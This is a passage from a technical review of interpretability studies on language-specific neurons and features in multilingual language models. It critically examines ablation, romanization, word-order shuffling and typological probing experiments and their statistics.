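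The result for Chinese contradicts that conclusion. Zeroing CRANE's Chinese neurons lowered accuracy by 0.0156 in Chinese, but by 0.0213 in English and 0.0378 in Vietnamese. Zeroing the random neurons lowered accuracy about twice as much in Chinese (0.0305) and less in the other two languages, so they scored 0.153 against CRANE's 0.078.

The best result also has a problem, because its Vietnamese accuracy of 0.2233 (201 correct answers out of 900) is below the 0.25 (225 correct) expected from guessing. A model that had lost all ability to read Vietnamese could get this accuracy if it favoured one answer letter, so the part of the drop below chance isn't evidence of further damage. If we count any accuracy below 0.25 as 0.25, the score falls from 0.475 to 0.407.

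Chance also affects the comparison between languages, because all three tests have four options. Zeroing the English neurons lowered the English score by 0.1096, more than it lowered either of the other scores. But English started 0.2079 above chance and lost 53% of that margin, while Chinese lost 69% of its margin and Vietnamese 75%. By this measure, zeroing CRANE's "English" neurons harmed English the least.

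In a second test, GPT-4o graded free answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 0.21, from 1.93 to 1.71, but the English score by 1.10. One random set reached a LangSpec-F1 of 0.44, close to the 0.53 of CRANE's English neurons. LangSpec-F1 doesn't correct for what random neurons achieve, so a value of 0.44 means little without a random control for comparison.

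The strongest evidence for the Vietnamese set comes from LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a further-trained version of the model. Le and Li zeroed the same neurons in it without repeating the selection. Vietnamese accuracy fell from 0.4067 to 0.2867, still above chance, while English and Chinese fell by only 0.029 and 0.022. On free answers, the Vietnamese score fell by 2.07 and the English score by 0.07, though the Chinese score also fell by 1.31. These figures suggest that Vietnamese depends on the selected neurons more than English does, but the chat model's results don't include random sets, which would make the evidence more convincing.

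Le and Li reported near-zero scores for LAPE, but they used zeroing and an older model, so the result may not hold for other models and interventions. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, setting LAPE neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to their mean activation on other languages lowered Belebele accuracy by 2.75 points on the target language and 0.07 points on the others. On MGSM, the drops were 6.96 and 0.88 points.

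### An audit of 17 models

Wu and colleagues also tested whether English and Chinese depend on separate neurons, using the same 17 models. They ranked neurons by the average size of a × ∂L/∂a, where a is the activation and L the loss. This product estimates how much the loss would change if a became zero. They chose the neurons using 32 sentences per language, then zeroed the top fraction and measured the loss on 12 other sentences.

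Selectivity here is the rise in loss on the neurons' own language minus the rise on the other language. Chinese selectivity was significantly positive in all 17 models. English selectivity was indistinguishable from zero in 12 and positive in five, so only those five showed the expected pattern for both languages.

The other 12 models may still have English neurons, because twelve test sentences give imprecise estimates, especially when the effects are large. In Llama-3.1-70B, even an English selectivity of −4.2 was not significantly different from zero.

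Chinese may also be more fragile than English. Suppose ablating either language's neurons damages that language by an extra amount s, and Chinese suffers an extra f from damage of any kind. Chinese selectivity is then s + f and English selectivity is s − f. In Llama-3.1-8B the values were 9.8 and −0.7, which fit this description if s is about 4.6 and f is about 5.3. The sum of the two selectivities, 2s, does not depend on f. Wu and colleagues found that this sum was significantly positive in all 17 models, which is better evidence of language-specific neurons than either selectivity alone.

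The pattern also depended on how they defined importance. In nine models, they selected neurons again, this time by the difference in activation between Chinese and English. Chinese selectivity was now significant in only seven of the nine, and English selectivity, which had mostly not been significant before, was also significant in seven. They conclude that some language-specific structure can be found in most models, but its location and strength depend on the method.

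For Llama-3.1-8B, the distribution-aware rule reversed the audit's main result, with a large effect for English and almost none for Chinese. This reversal depended on including Japanese in the comparison and on replacing activations with means instead of zeros. A claim such as "Chinese has its own neurons and English does not" is therefore incomplete without the selection rule, the replacement value and the languages compared.

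### Checklist

- Compare the selected units with random ones that match in number, layer and typical activity, and change both by the same amount.
- When steering, compare the direction with random directions of equal length and with the direction for another language.
- Test every set on every language, using translations of the same sentences, and include a language with the same script.
- Try several strengths and layers, choose among them on one set of texts, and report results on another.
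- Draw at least 19 random sets and report how much they vary.
- Give the damage to the target language and to the others as separate numbers, not only as a ratio or an F1 score.
- Measure output language, fluency and task accuracy separately, and read a sample of the outputs.
- Compare accuracy with chance, and don't interpret differences between scores at or below it.
- Repeat the selection with a second definition of importance.

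## Sorting units by their response to changed script and word order

Ablating all the neurons that LAPE assigns to Hindi can show that the model uses them, but not what they respond to. Some may respond to Devanagari letters, others to common Hindi words or to the word order of Hindi sentences. To tell these apart, Verma and colleagues altered the text and ran the selection again. They then separately ablated the neurons that LAPE selected both times and those it selected only the first time. They conclude that the neurons selected both times matter most when the model generates text. In the smallest model, their word-order results support this conclusion, but their script results contradict it.

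### Repeating the selection on altered text

Romanization rewrites a text in Latin letters without changing its language. Verma and colleagues used the ICU Transliterator, a rule-based program, to romanize translated sentences from FLORES+ in 11 languages. They ran the selection on the original text and on romanized versions with and without diacritics (marks such as the line over ā). In a separate experiment, they shuffled the words within each sentence of a larger mixture of texts and ran the selection on the original and shuffled versions. Both experiments used LAPE for neurons and SAE-LAPE for SAE features.

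They compared the selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no neurons in common. Suppose LAPE selects 100 Hindi neurons on the original text and 100 on the altered text, with 40 in both sets. The two sets contain 160 different neurons in total, so the similarity is 40/160, or 0.25, although 40% of each set is shared. For two sets of equal size that share a fraction s of their members, the similarity is J = s / (2 − s).

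For the interventions, Verma and colleagues took the neurons that LAPE selected on the original text and divided them in two ways. In the first division, the romanization-overlap set contains the neurons that LAPE also selected on the romanized text, and the only-native set contains the rest. In the second, the shuffling-overlap set contains those that LAPE also selected on the shuffled text, and the only-unshuffled set contains the rest.

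### How many units LAPE selects again

Romanization changed most of the selection, while shuffling left most of it in place.

| Versions compared | Jaccard similarity | Shared units, if the sets are equally large |
|---|---|---|
| Original and romanized, Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.11 | 20% |
| Original and romanized, Llama-3-8B | about 0.25 | 40% |
| Original and shuffled | about 0.60 | 75% |

For most languages, the similarity between the units selected for the original text and those selected for its romanized version was below 0.3, for both neurons and SAE features. Spanish was the exception because it already uses Latin letters. The units for romanized text had almost no overlap with those for English, so romanized Hindi does not simply activate the English units. Even removing just the diacritics changed many of the selected units.

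Some neurons seem to respond to a language in both its original script and its romanized form. LAPE keeps only 1% of the neurons, so two random selections of that size would have a similarity of about 0.005. The original and romanized sets have a similarity of 0.11, about 20 times higher, although Verma and colleagues describe them as nearly disjoint.

Differences in the input tokens do not fully explain the low overlap. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between neurons rose towards the middle of the model but peaked at only about 0.3, around layer 9 of 16. The overlap between SAE features stayed low in every layer.

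Shuffling keeps the script and nearly all the tokens. A neuron that responds to a particular Hindi word fires about as often wherever the word stands, so LAPE selects it again. The similarity was often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and languages in Cyrillic script. The values for Chinese, Japanese and Thai may be misleadingly high, because these languages normally have no spaces between words, and if the shuffling program split the text at spaces, it left many sentences almost unchanged. This can't explain the stability of Korean or Russian, which use spaces.

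SAE features were less stable than neurons in several Latin-script languages. Verma and colleagues suggest that some of these features respond to local word patterns, which shuffling destroys.

#### Whether the models understand romanized text

A model might activate different units on romanized Hindi simply because it can't read the text. To check this, Verma and colleagues had the models translate original and romanized sentences into English after eight examples. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference translation.

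| Language | Llama-3.2-1B, original | Llama-3.2-1B, romanized | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

They conclude that the larger models understand romanized text but still process it with different units. Llama-3-8B translated romanized Russian almost as well as Russian in Cyrillic, which supports this conclusion, but the scores for Japanese, and for Hindi in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, do not support it. The paper's main results come from Llama-3.2-1B, which understood little of the romanized Hindi, so poor understanding may explain part of the low overlap for Hindi in that model.

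The form of romanization may also matter. A letter-by-letter scheme turns भारत, the Hindi name for India, into "bhārata", whereas people who type Hindi in Latin letters usually write "Bharat". The models were probably trained on much more text with the informal spelling.

#### A side effect of romanizing every language

Verma and colleagues romanized all the languages before repeating the selection. A neuron's LAPE score depends on how its responses to the different languages compare, so the score could change even if the neuron's response to a particular language stayed the same.

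Suppose a neuron responds mostly to Latin letters and fires on 60% of English tokens but only 2% of tokens in Hindi, Russian and Chinese. Its entropy across the four languages is 0.40 nats, low enough that LAPE would probably label it an English neuron. If romanizing the other three languages raises its firing rate to 30% in each, the entropy rises to 1.33, close to the maximum of 1.39. LAPE then drops the neuron, even though its firing rate on English hasn't changed. Because LAPE keeps a fixed 1% of neurons, others that separate the romanized languages well could take its place.

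Romanization leaves English text practically unchanged, so no English neuron should drop out because of its response to English. Yet Verma and colleagues obtained an only-native set for English, and changing those neurons had a clear effect on perplexity. LAPE most likely dropped them because the text in the other languages had changed.

This is an inference from the design, and the size of the effect is unknown. Spanish could be used to estimate it. Romanization with diacritics leaves Spanish text unchanged too, so if the similarity is below 1, the difference must come from the other languages. Romanizing one language at a time would avoid most of the problem.

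### Ablating each set

Verma and colleagues intervened only on neurons, in all layers at once, and measured perplexity on 100 FLORES+ sentences per language. For the word-order sets, they set the activations to zero. These are the perplexity ratios in Llama-3.2-1B:

| Language | Neurons set to zero | Selected neurons | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Shuffling overlap | 1.12 | 0.95 |
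| English | Only-unshuffled | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Hindi | Shuffling overlap | 2.79 | 1.06 |
| Hindi | Only-unshuffled | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| French | Shuffling overlap | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| French | Only-unshuffled | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | Shuffling overlap | 1.22 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | Only-unshuffled | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Ablating the shuffling-overlap set raised perplexity more than ablating the only-unshuffled set in all four languages. The effect was large only in Hindi, where perplexity almost tripled. In the other languages it rose by 12% to 22%.

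Zeroing the Hindi set also made the model mix scripts within words. Given a prompt about the tenants of Lockwood Gardens, the model normally continued in Devanagari. After the ablation, it wrote "lockwood" with a Devanagari "l" followed by Latin letters. Another continuation contained "कriminal", which starts with a Devanagari "k". In Gemma-2-2B, the same kind of ablation turned the Chinese name for Stanford into "斯坦ford".

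In these examples the model seems to complete the word it was going to write, but changes script partway through. This suggests that the neurons help keep the script consistent and have less influence on which word comes next. Verma and colleagues report no such mixing within words after ablating the only-unshuffled or random neurons. However, they give selected examples and no count of how often the mixing happened.

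Latin letters may appear in these words because a model's intermediate layers often represent the next word in romanized form before the model switches to the native script, as Saji, Husain and colleagues found in *RomanLens* (2025). If the Hindi neurons help with that switch, removing them could leave part of the word in Latin letters. Neither study tested this explanation.

For the script sets, Verma and colleagues used cross-language replacement instead of zeroing. They gave the English neurons their average activations on Hindi text, and the Hindi neurons their averages on English text. These are the perplexity ratios, again in Llama-3.2-1B:

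| Language | Neurons replaced | Selected neurons | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Romanization overlap | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| English | Only-native | 1.50 | 0.96 |
| Hindi | Romanization overlap | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Hindi | Only-native | 0.31 | 0.97 |

Here the neurons that LAPE selected in both scripts changed perplexity by only about 5% in either direction, while the only-native neurons had a large effect in both languages. The Hindi ratio of 0.31 is the apparent improvement described earlier, in which the model often switched to English.

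### Does importance follow invariance?

From these experiments, Verma and colleagues conclude that the neurons most necessary for generation are those that stay selected when the script or word order changes. They contrast this invariance with typological alignment, which they measured separately with probes.

The word-order results fit the paper's conclusion, but the script results do not. In the script experiment, the invariant neurons are the romanization-overlap set. Intervening on them had almost no effect, while intervening on the sensitive neurons made the model stop producing Hindi. The paper's appendix reaches a different conclusion from the main text, describing the neurons that do not depend on script as causally unimportant and stating that "script-related neurons are most causally important".

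The appendix's interpretation explains both experiments in Llama-3.2-1B. Shuffling the words changes neither the script nor the tokens, so neurons tied to script and tokens count as invariant. Romanization changes both, so the same neurons count as sensitive. If these neurons drive generation, ablating them should do the most damage in both experiments, despite the different labels.

| Hindi neurons | If invariance determines importance | If ties to script and tokens determine it | Observed perplexity ratio |
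|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling overlap | Large effect | Large effect | 2.79 |
| Only-unshuffled | Small effect | Small effect | 1.08 |
| Romanization overlap | Large effect | Small effect | 1.05 |
| Only-native | Small effect | Large effect | 0.31 |

Both explanations predict the same results for word order, so only the script experiment can distinguish them. In this model, its results clearly favour the explanation that the units are tied to script and tokens.

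If 75% of a language's neurons are still selected after shuffling and 80% are no longer selected after romanization, at least 55% must be in both influential sets (75 + 80 − 100). This estimate is rough because the percentages are averages over languages and the two experiments used different texts to select neurons. Even so, many neurons in the shuffling-overlap set are probably also in the only-native set. In that case, it makes little sense to attribute their importance to invariance, since they are no longer selected after romanization.

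#### The size of the sets

The number of neurons may also explain part of the pattern, because the larger set had the larger effect in both experiments. By the same percentages, the shuffling-overlap set is about three times as large as the only-unshuffled set, and the only-native set is about four times as large as the romanization-overlap set.

Changing the same number of random neurons does much less damage, but this control doesn't rule out that the larger set does more damage only because it contains more language-associated neurons. For Hindi, changing the shuffling-overlap set raised the logarithm of perplexity about 13 times as much as changing the only-unshuffled set. A threefold difference in size can't explain this if damage grows in proportion to the number of neurons. But damage may grow faster than that, as in the earlier example where removing two features raised the loss seven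 times as much as removing one. Drawing an equal number of neurons from each set would remove this problem.

### Results in other models

The word-order pattern is much less regular in the other two models Verma and colleagues tested. The table gives perplexity ratios after zeroing, with the random control in brackets.

| Language | Neurons set to zero | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
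| English | Shuffling overlap | 0.93 (0.99) | 3.05 (0.31) |
| English | Only-unshuffled | 0.83 (0.99) | 0.80 (0.31) |
| Hindi | Shuffling overlap | 4.35 (1.02) | 1.11 (0.95) |
| Hindi | Only-unshuffled | 0.86 (1.02) | 0.40 (2.56) |
| French | Shuffling overlap | 0.96 (0.96) | 1.55 (0.95) |
| French | Only-unshuffled | 0.87 (1.02) | 1.26 (1.40) |
| Chinese | Shuffling overlap | 1.24 (0.99) | 0.84 (0.15) |
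| Chinese | Only-unshuffled | 0.93 (0.98) | 0.08 (3.15) |

In Llama-3-8B, the claim that the shuffling-overlap neurons are necessary holds for Hindi and, more weakly, for Chinese. For French, zeroing them had the same effect as zeroing random neurons. For English, zeroing them lowered perplexity, the opposite of its effect in the smaller model. Verma and colleagues nevertheless describe the two Llama models as qualitatively similar.

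The Gemma results are hard to interpret because the random controls vary so much. Zeroing one random set cut perplexity on Chinese by 85%, while zeroing another more than tripled it. Zeroing the Chinese shuffling-overlap set gave a perplexity ratio of 0.84, so perplexity fell. The paper counts this as a large increase relative to the control, but only because perplexity fell much further with the control. With one random set per comparison, we can't tell whether the selected neurons or the random ones produced the difference.

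The script results also vary between models. Replacing the only-native Hindi neurons raised perplexity to 7.74 times its original value in Llama-3-8B but cut it to 0.31 times in Llama-3.2-1B. Verma and colleagues attribute both results to language switching, and suggest that the larger model sometimes switched to languages such as Bengali instead of English. The effect in English also reversed, with perplexity at 1.50 times its original value in the smaller model and 0.82 times in the larger one. In both models and both languages, though, replacing the only-native set changed perplexity more than replacing the romanization-overlap set did.

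Gemma-2-2B fits this pattern for English, with a perplexity ratio of 5.21 for the only-native set and 0.90 for the romanization-overlap set. Hindi is an exception, because replacing the romanization-overlap set more than doubled perplexity (2.23, against 1.04 for the control), while replacing the only-native set lowered it (0.68). This is the only script result that favours the invariance claim, although the paper's summary reports smaller effects for the overlap neurons in Gemma too. Ties to script and tokens therefore explain most, but not all, of the results better than invariance does.

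### Problems with the measurements

The two experiments used different interventions, which may be similar in practice. Hindi neurons rarely fire on English text, so their average activation there is probably close to zero. Replacing their values with that average would then be similar to zeroing them. Running both interventions on all four sets would show whether the choice matters.

The statistical tests also make the results look more certain than they are, because each compares the selected neurons with only one random set. The English shuffling-overlap result in Llama-3.2-1B has a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁰, but the two English controls in the same experiment had ratios of 0.95 and 1.04. Chance alone therefore produced a gap between them almost as large as the selected neurons' 12% effect.

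Both experiments selected neurons using the FLORES+ development sentences, and the interventions were tested on the first 100 FLORES+ sentences. This overlap between selection and test text may exaggerate the effects.

The perplexities before the interventions also seem too high. Dividing the change in perplexity by the relative change gave the earlier estimate of about 2,400 for English in Llama-3.2-1B. For Chinese in the same model, this calculation gives roughly 11,000 to 13,000 in three of the four comparisons and about 4,400 in the fourth. For English, it gives about 150 to 310 in Llama-3-8B and about 280 in Gemma-2-2B.

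A few sentences with extreme values may be skewing the averages. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the Hindi shuffling-overlap set gave an average perplexity ratio of 1.11, a rise, but an average change of −34, a fall. This can happen if perplexity rises proportionally on many sentences but falls a long way on a few that started very high. Medians would be more informative, as would a count of the languages and scripts in the output.

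### Serbian in two scripts

Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a simple mapping converts one script into the other. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used this to test whether SAE features depend on script in five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The test used 30 groups of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. For each sentence, Karne recorded which SAE features were active at the last token, then compared these sets by Jaccard similarity.

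| Sentences compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in two scripts | 0.58 |
| Original and paraphrase in the same script | 0.54 |
| Original and paraphrase in different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in the same script | 0.31 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

Similarity was about twice as high for the same sentence in two scripts as for unrelated sentences. Karne concludes that the features capture meaning more than spelling, and that changing the script makes less difference than paraphrasing. The second claim depends on model size. In the 270M model, paraphrases in the same script were more similar (0.60 to 0.63) than identical sentences in different scripts (0.50). In the 27B model, the order was reversed, with about 0.50 for paraphrases and 0.65 for identical sentences.

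Similarity between unrelated sentences fell only from 0.31 to 0.28 when the script changed, but to 0.19 when Serbian was compared with English. Serbian in Latin letters was hardly more similar to English than Serbian in Cyrillic was. Some features therefore seem to respond to Serbian in either script, which is unexpected given Verma and colleagues' emphasis on script.

#### Why the two studies can both be right

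Karne counted all active features, including those for topics and meanings that many languages share. Verma and colleagues counted only units that were much more active in one language or a few. Suppose a sentence activates 100 features in each script, and five of them are language-associated. If all five change with the script and the other 95 stay the same, the similarity is 95/105, or 0.90, over all the features but zero over the language-associated ones.

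The training data may also explain some of the difference. Both Serbian scripts are in everyday use, so the models have probably seen plenty of each, but they have seen much less Japanese or Hindi in the form that a transliteration program produces. Overlap between scripts rose with model size in both studies, from 0.11 to 0.25 in the Llama models that Verma and colleagues tested and from 0.50 to 0.65 in Karne's Gemma models. The separation that Verma and colleagues found is therefore weaker in larger models, although they stress that it persists.

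Karne did not change any features, and acknowledges that overlap does not show whether the model uses the shared features. Saji and colleagues provide some evidence by moving activations between prompts. They found that models encode concepts similarly in native and romanized script. But this result concerns the meaning of words, so the choice of output language could still depend on units tied to script.

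### A more direct test

Researchers could test whether Hindi neurons respond to the language or to Devanagari by ablating the same neurons on Hindi prompts in Devanagari and in another script. Neurons that represent Hindi itself should affect the output in both cases, while neurons tied to Devanagari should affect it only when the model reads or writes that script. Verma and colleagues tested their interventions only on text in its original script.

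Such a test should sort neurons by their response to both shuffled word order and romanization, so that neurons that still respond to shuffled text but not to romanized text form a separate group. Each group should contain the same number of neurons, and the researchers should romanize Hindi while leaving the comparison languages unchanged. They should also count how often the output changes language and how often it changes only script. The experiments so far cover only MLP blocks, not attention heads, which may also control script.

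SAE features could go through the same procedure. Andrylie and colleagues suppressed language-specific features in Llama-3.2-1B by subtracting each feature's direction at every token, scaled to 20% of the feature's maximum activation. This raised perplexity mainly in the target language and harmed other languages less than suppressing LAPE neurons did, although English again behaved differently. They did not sort the features by their response to script.

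Serbian would be better than Hindi for a first test. Converting text between its scripts loses nothing, and the models are more likely to understand both versions. If an ablation then affected only one script, that would probably not be because the models couldn't read the other.

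## Testing the role of grammar and typology

Romanization and shuffling test whether a unit responds to script or word order. A unit might instead respond to deeper properties, such as a language's family or whether its verbs come last. Typology is the study of how languages differ in such properties. Verma and colleagues measured how closely each unit's activity matches these properties and concluded that a close match doesn't make a unit important for generation. Other researchers have altered the grammar of models' output by changing grammatical signals inside them, but mostly in components that LAPE would not select.

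### Measuring typological alignment

The measurement needs a numerical description of each language. *URIEL and lang2vec* (Littell, Mortensen and colleagues, 2017) provides one by combining several linguistic databases into a collection, URIEL, which researchers read with the lang2vec tool. The tool represents each language as a list of numbers. One entry might be 1 if the object comes before the verb and 0 if it comes after. Others describe the language's sounds, its family and where people speak it.

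Verma and colleagues compare units with these entries in four steps:

1. Run text in each language through the model and average each unit's activation over all tokens. This gives one number, x, per unit and language.
2. For each unit and each property, fit y = βx + ε across the languages, where y is the value of the property. A small penalty (ridge regression) keeps β from becoming too large.
3. Fit β on four fifths of the languages and predict y for the rest. Repeat this five times, so that each language is held out once, and average the five R² scores.
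4. For each unit, keep the best R² in each group of properties (family, syntax and phonology), then average over the units in a set.

On the held-out languages,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of y. A perfect prediction scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse prediction gets a negative score.

#### Few languages

The romanization experiment used 11 languages. If the probing used the same ones, each held-out group contained only two or three, so a modest change in the predictions could greatly change R². For example, if a group has two languages with true values of 0 and 1, predictions of 0.3 and 0.7 give an R² of 0.64, while predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 give −0.96.

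If both held-out languages have the same value, the denominator is zero and R² is undefined. To avoid this in all five groups, at least five languages must have the property and at least five must lack it. No language family among the 11 languages meets this condition, because eight are Indo-European and three are not, and the largest branch, Indo-Aryan, has four. Family scores for these languages could therefore be computed from only some of the groups.

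Holding out one language at a time also doesn't remove its relatives. Russian and Bulgarian are the only Slavic languages among the 11 and the only ones written in Cyrillic. A unit that responds to Cyrillic letters would separate the Slavic languages from the rest perfectly, without representing anything about their grammar.

#### Many properties

Taking the best score over many properties further raises the score expected by chance. With 11 languages, an ordinary regression on a single unrelated property gives an R² of 0.54 or more about 1% of the time. With 100 independent properties, the chance that at least one reaches 0.54 is 63%. Holding out languages lowers the individual scores, but step 4 still picks the best score using the same languages that produced the scores.

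The properties are not fully independent. *Less is More* (2025) treats redundancy as a known problem of these language descriptions, so 100 properties offer fewer than 100 separate chances of a lucky match. To estimate how much lucky matches still inflate the scores, a researcher could randomly assign the descriptions to the wrong languages, repeat all four steps and compare the results with the real scores.

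Many of the values are also guesses. URIEL relies heavily on the World Atlas of Language Structures, in which over 80% of the data is missing, according to *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025). *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (2024) found that languages with any known syntax values most often had between 11 and 15. One version of URIEL fills the gaps with values from the most similar languages. When *URIEL+* (2024) tested this method for a successor database, the average error was 0.23 for syntax and 0.19 for phonology, on a scale from 0 to 1. Widely spoken languages probably have fewer gaps. But where a syntax value comes from a language's relatives, a unit that responds to the language family will seem to respond to syntax too.

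### What the probes found

These problems affect every set of units, so differences between sets are more informative than the scores themselves. In Llama-3.2-1B, the romanization-overlap set scored highest on family, syntax and phonology, for both neurons and SAE features. Units selected on only one version of the text scored lower. Verma and colleagues conclude that abstract information about languages is concentrated in units that don't depend on script.

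The mix of languages in the sets may explain part of this difference. Romanization barely changes English or Spanish text, so units for these languages are more likely to be selected twice. If the probing sets pool all languages, as the paper's description suggests, the overlap set contains a larger share of English and Spanish units than the only-native set does. The pattern is also weaker in Gemma-2-2B, where neurons scored similarly in all the sets.

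Units selected on both the original and the shuffled text did not have higher alignment scores than units selected on only one. Neurons had similar scores whether LAPE selected them on the original text, the shuffled text or both. SAE features selected on both versions scored lower than those selected on only one.

The scores also changed with depth. In Llama-3.2-1B, SAE features predicted language family from the early layers, but predicted phonology mainly in the deepest ones. They scored higher than neurons only in the early layers. In Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored higher for family and syntax in every layer, while SAE features scored higher for phonology. Since these models learn from text and not speech, a phonology score may reflect spelling or language family, and doesn't show that the model represents sounds.

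### From alignment to causal importance

Verma and colleagues argue that typological alignment does not predict causal importance. In Llama-3.2-1B, the romanization-overlap neurons had the highest alignment, but replacing their activations changed perplexity much less than replacing those of the only-native neurons, which were less aligned. The overlap neurons also had small effects in Llama-3-8B, with perplexity ratios of 0.95 for English and 1.06 for Hindi.

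This result cannot show that invariance predicts importance better than alignment does, because the romanization-overlap neurons are both the best aligned and the script-invariant ones. Their small effect counts equally against both explanations.

The shuffling experiment provides better evidence. In Llama-3.2-1B, the shuffling-overlap and only-unshuffled neurons had similar alignment scores, but zeroing the shuffling-overlap neurons damaged Hindi far more than zeroing the others. Average alignment can't explain this difference, though the number of neurons or their ties to script might (see the previous section).

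#### What the interventions could miss

The researchers didn't select any set of neurons by alignment score. They only compared the average alignment of the romanization and shuffling sets. A large set can contain a few strongly aligned neurons without their raising its average much, and replacing the whole set doesn't show what those few do. A direct test would ablate the most aligned neurons and compare the effect with that of ablating an equal number of poorly aligned ones.

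The choice of languages also limits the romanization test. It swapped average activations between Hindi and English, which are both Indo-European. A neuron that averages 2 on every Indo-European language and 0 on all others would perfectly predict whether a language is Indo-European, but replacing its Hindi average with its English average would leave it at 2. Replacing its Hindi average with its Japanese average would change it to 0, which would test whether the model uses the neuron's distinction between families.

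Perplexity may also change too little to show that a model has lost a single grammatical distinction. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens contains three verbs that must agree with their subjects, and an ablation halves the probability of the correct form of each, from 0.8 to 0.4. The loss on each verb rises by ln 2, or 0.69, but the average loss over the passage rises by only 0.021. The perplexity ratio is 1.02, well within the range of the random controls in the shuffling experiment.

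### Changing grammar inside the model

Other studies measure grammatical choices directly, for example by testing whether the model prefers "is" or "are". They provide causal evidence about grammar that perplexity on ordinary sentences cannot.

#### Agreement and missing objects

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested whether a grammatical signal found in one language also works in another. They used four models, including Llama-3.2-1B, and 15 languages, with 7 to 13 languages for each of three constructions:

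- In number agreement, "The man near the cabinet" requires "is", while "The men near the cabinet" requires "are".
- In gender agreement, "James lied because" leads to "he", while "Mary lied because" leads to "she".
- In a filler–gap construction, "I know what she saw" can end there, while "I know that she saw" needs an object.

For each pair, they recorded the residual stream on both versions at the same position. They then trained a single direction, a, so that the following replacement would switch the model's prediction:

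b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a

Here b is the vector from the sentence being changed and s is the vector from its partner. If b comes from "The man" and s from "The men", the replacement gives b the plural sentence's value along the direction a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. To test transfer between languages, the team trained the direction a on English pairs and used it on Italian pairs, for example to switch "è" (is) to "sono" (are).

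The directions worked across languages in all three constructions. Their effect was stronger than in two controls: one used sentences that led to arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give", and the other used sentences from one of the other constructions. The directions also transferred when tested with words not used in training, such as "has" and "have". With these new words, though, the advantage over arbitrary words was mostly not significant for filler–gap sentences.

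Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax. The team predicted the strength of the effect from the distance between two languages' lang2vec syntax entries, allowing for differences between models and between languages. An increase of one standard deviation in distance lowered the effect by 0.32 to 1.04, depending on the construction and position, and the relationship was significant in all nine cases. Language family alone explained the pattern poorly.

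In mGPT, a model whose training data is public, the languages that transferred most to and from others tended to be those with the most typical syntax. Transfer correlated with syntactic typicality at 0.59, 0.85 and 0.75 for the three constructions. The number of training documents was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.23, 0.72 and 0.20. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are only suggestive, since each construction had at most 13 languages.

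The experiments show that a shared grammatical signal can control the output, but they don't show that syntactic similarity is the reason for stronger transfer. Boguraev and colleagues found that languages with similar syntax also tend to share more tokens and more related words, and they did not have enough data to separate the effects of these similarities. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the signals also transferred between languages with different scripts.

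#### Word order in translation

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examines when a model determines the word order of a translation. Suppose a model is translating "I saw the green car" into French and has written "J'ai vu la". The next word should be "voiture" (car), because French puts the noun before this adjective. In a second prompt, the model is translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the word after the article should be "rode" (red).

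The experiment copies one layer's activations from the Dutch prompt into the French one and measures the probabilities of the possible next words. "Verte" (French for "green") would mean only the word order has changed. "Groene" (Dutch for "green") would mean the language has changed as well, and "rode" (Dutch for "red") would mean the content has too. In Llama 3 8B, "verte" became the most likely of these words when the experiment copied layer 14, "groene" from layer 17 and "rode" from layer 19.

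The paper repeated this with three kinds of sentence, covering the order of nouns and adjectives, of verbs and objects, and of modal and main verbs.

| Model | Word order only | Word order and language | Word order, language and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.35 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.27 to 0.52 | 0.41 to 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.05 to 0.09 | 0.11 to 0.21 | 0.31 to 0.57 |

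*Largest rise in the probability of the matching word after copying one layer. Ranges cover the three kinds of sentence.*

In eight of the nine combinations of model and sentence type, the word-order effect peaked in an earlier layer than the language effect. The exception was Llama 3 with verbs and objects, where both peaked at layer 14. In two of the eight, both from mGPT, the word-order effect rounds to zero, so its peak layer means little. For modal verbs, Aya Expanse and Llama 3 showed an effect of 0.10 to 0.12 when the new word order put the main verb first, and none in the other direction. The evidence for a separate word-order stage is therefore moderate in the two larger models and very weak in mGPT.

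A different method, decoding the middle layers of Llama 3 into words, supports the same order of events. In a translation from German into French, the model ranked the English noun "apple" above "red" before it produced the French noun "pomme". It had apparently selected the French word order while its predicted words were still in English.

#### Heads that respond to word order

The paper then copied single attention heads within the layer that switched the word order. One head stood out in both Llama 3 (head 25 in layer 14) and Aya Expanse (head 0 in layer 15). Copying either one raised the probability of words that fitted the new order, by up to three to five times as much as copying an average head in that layer, and only weakly favored the new language. In mGPT, the effect was spread over several heads, and the strongest also affected the choice of language.

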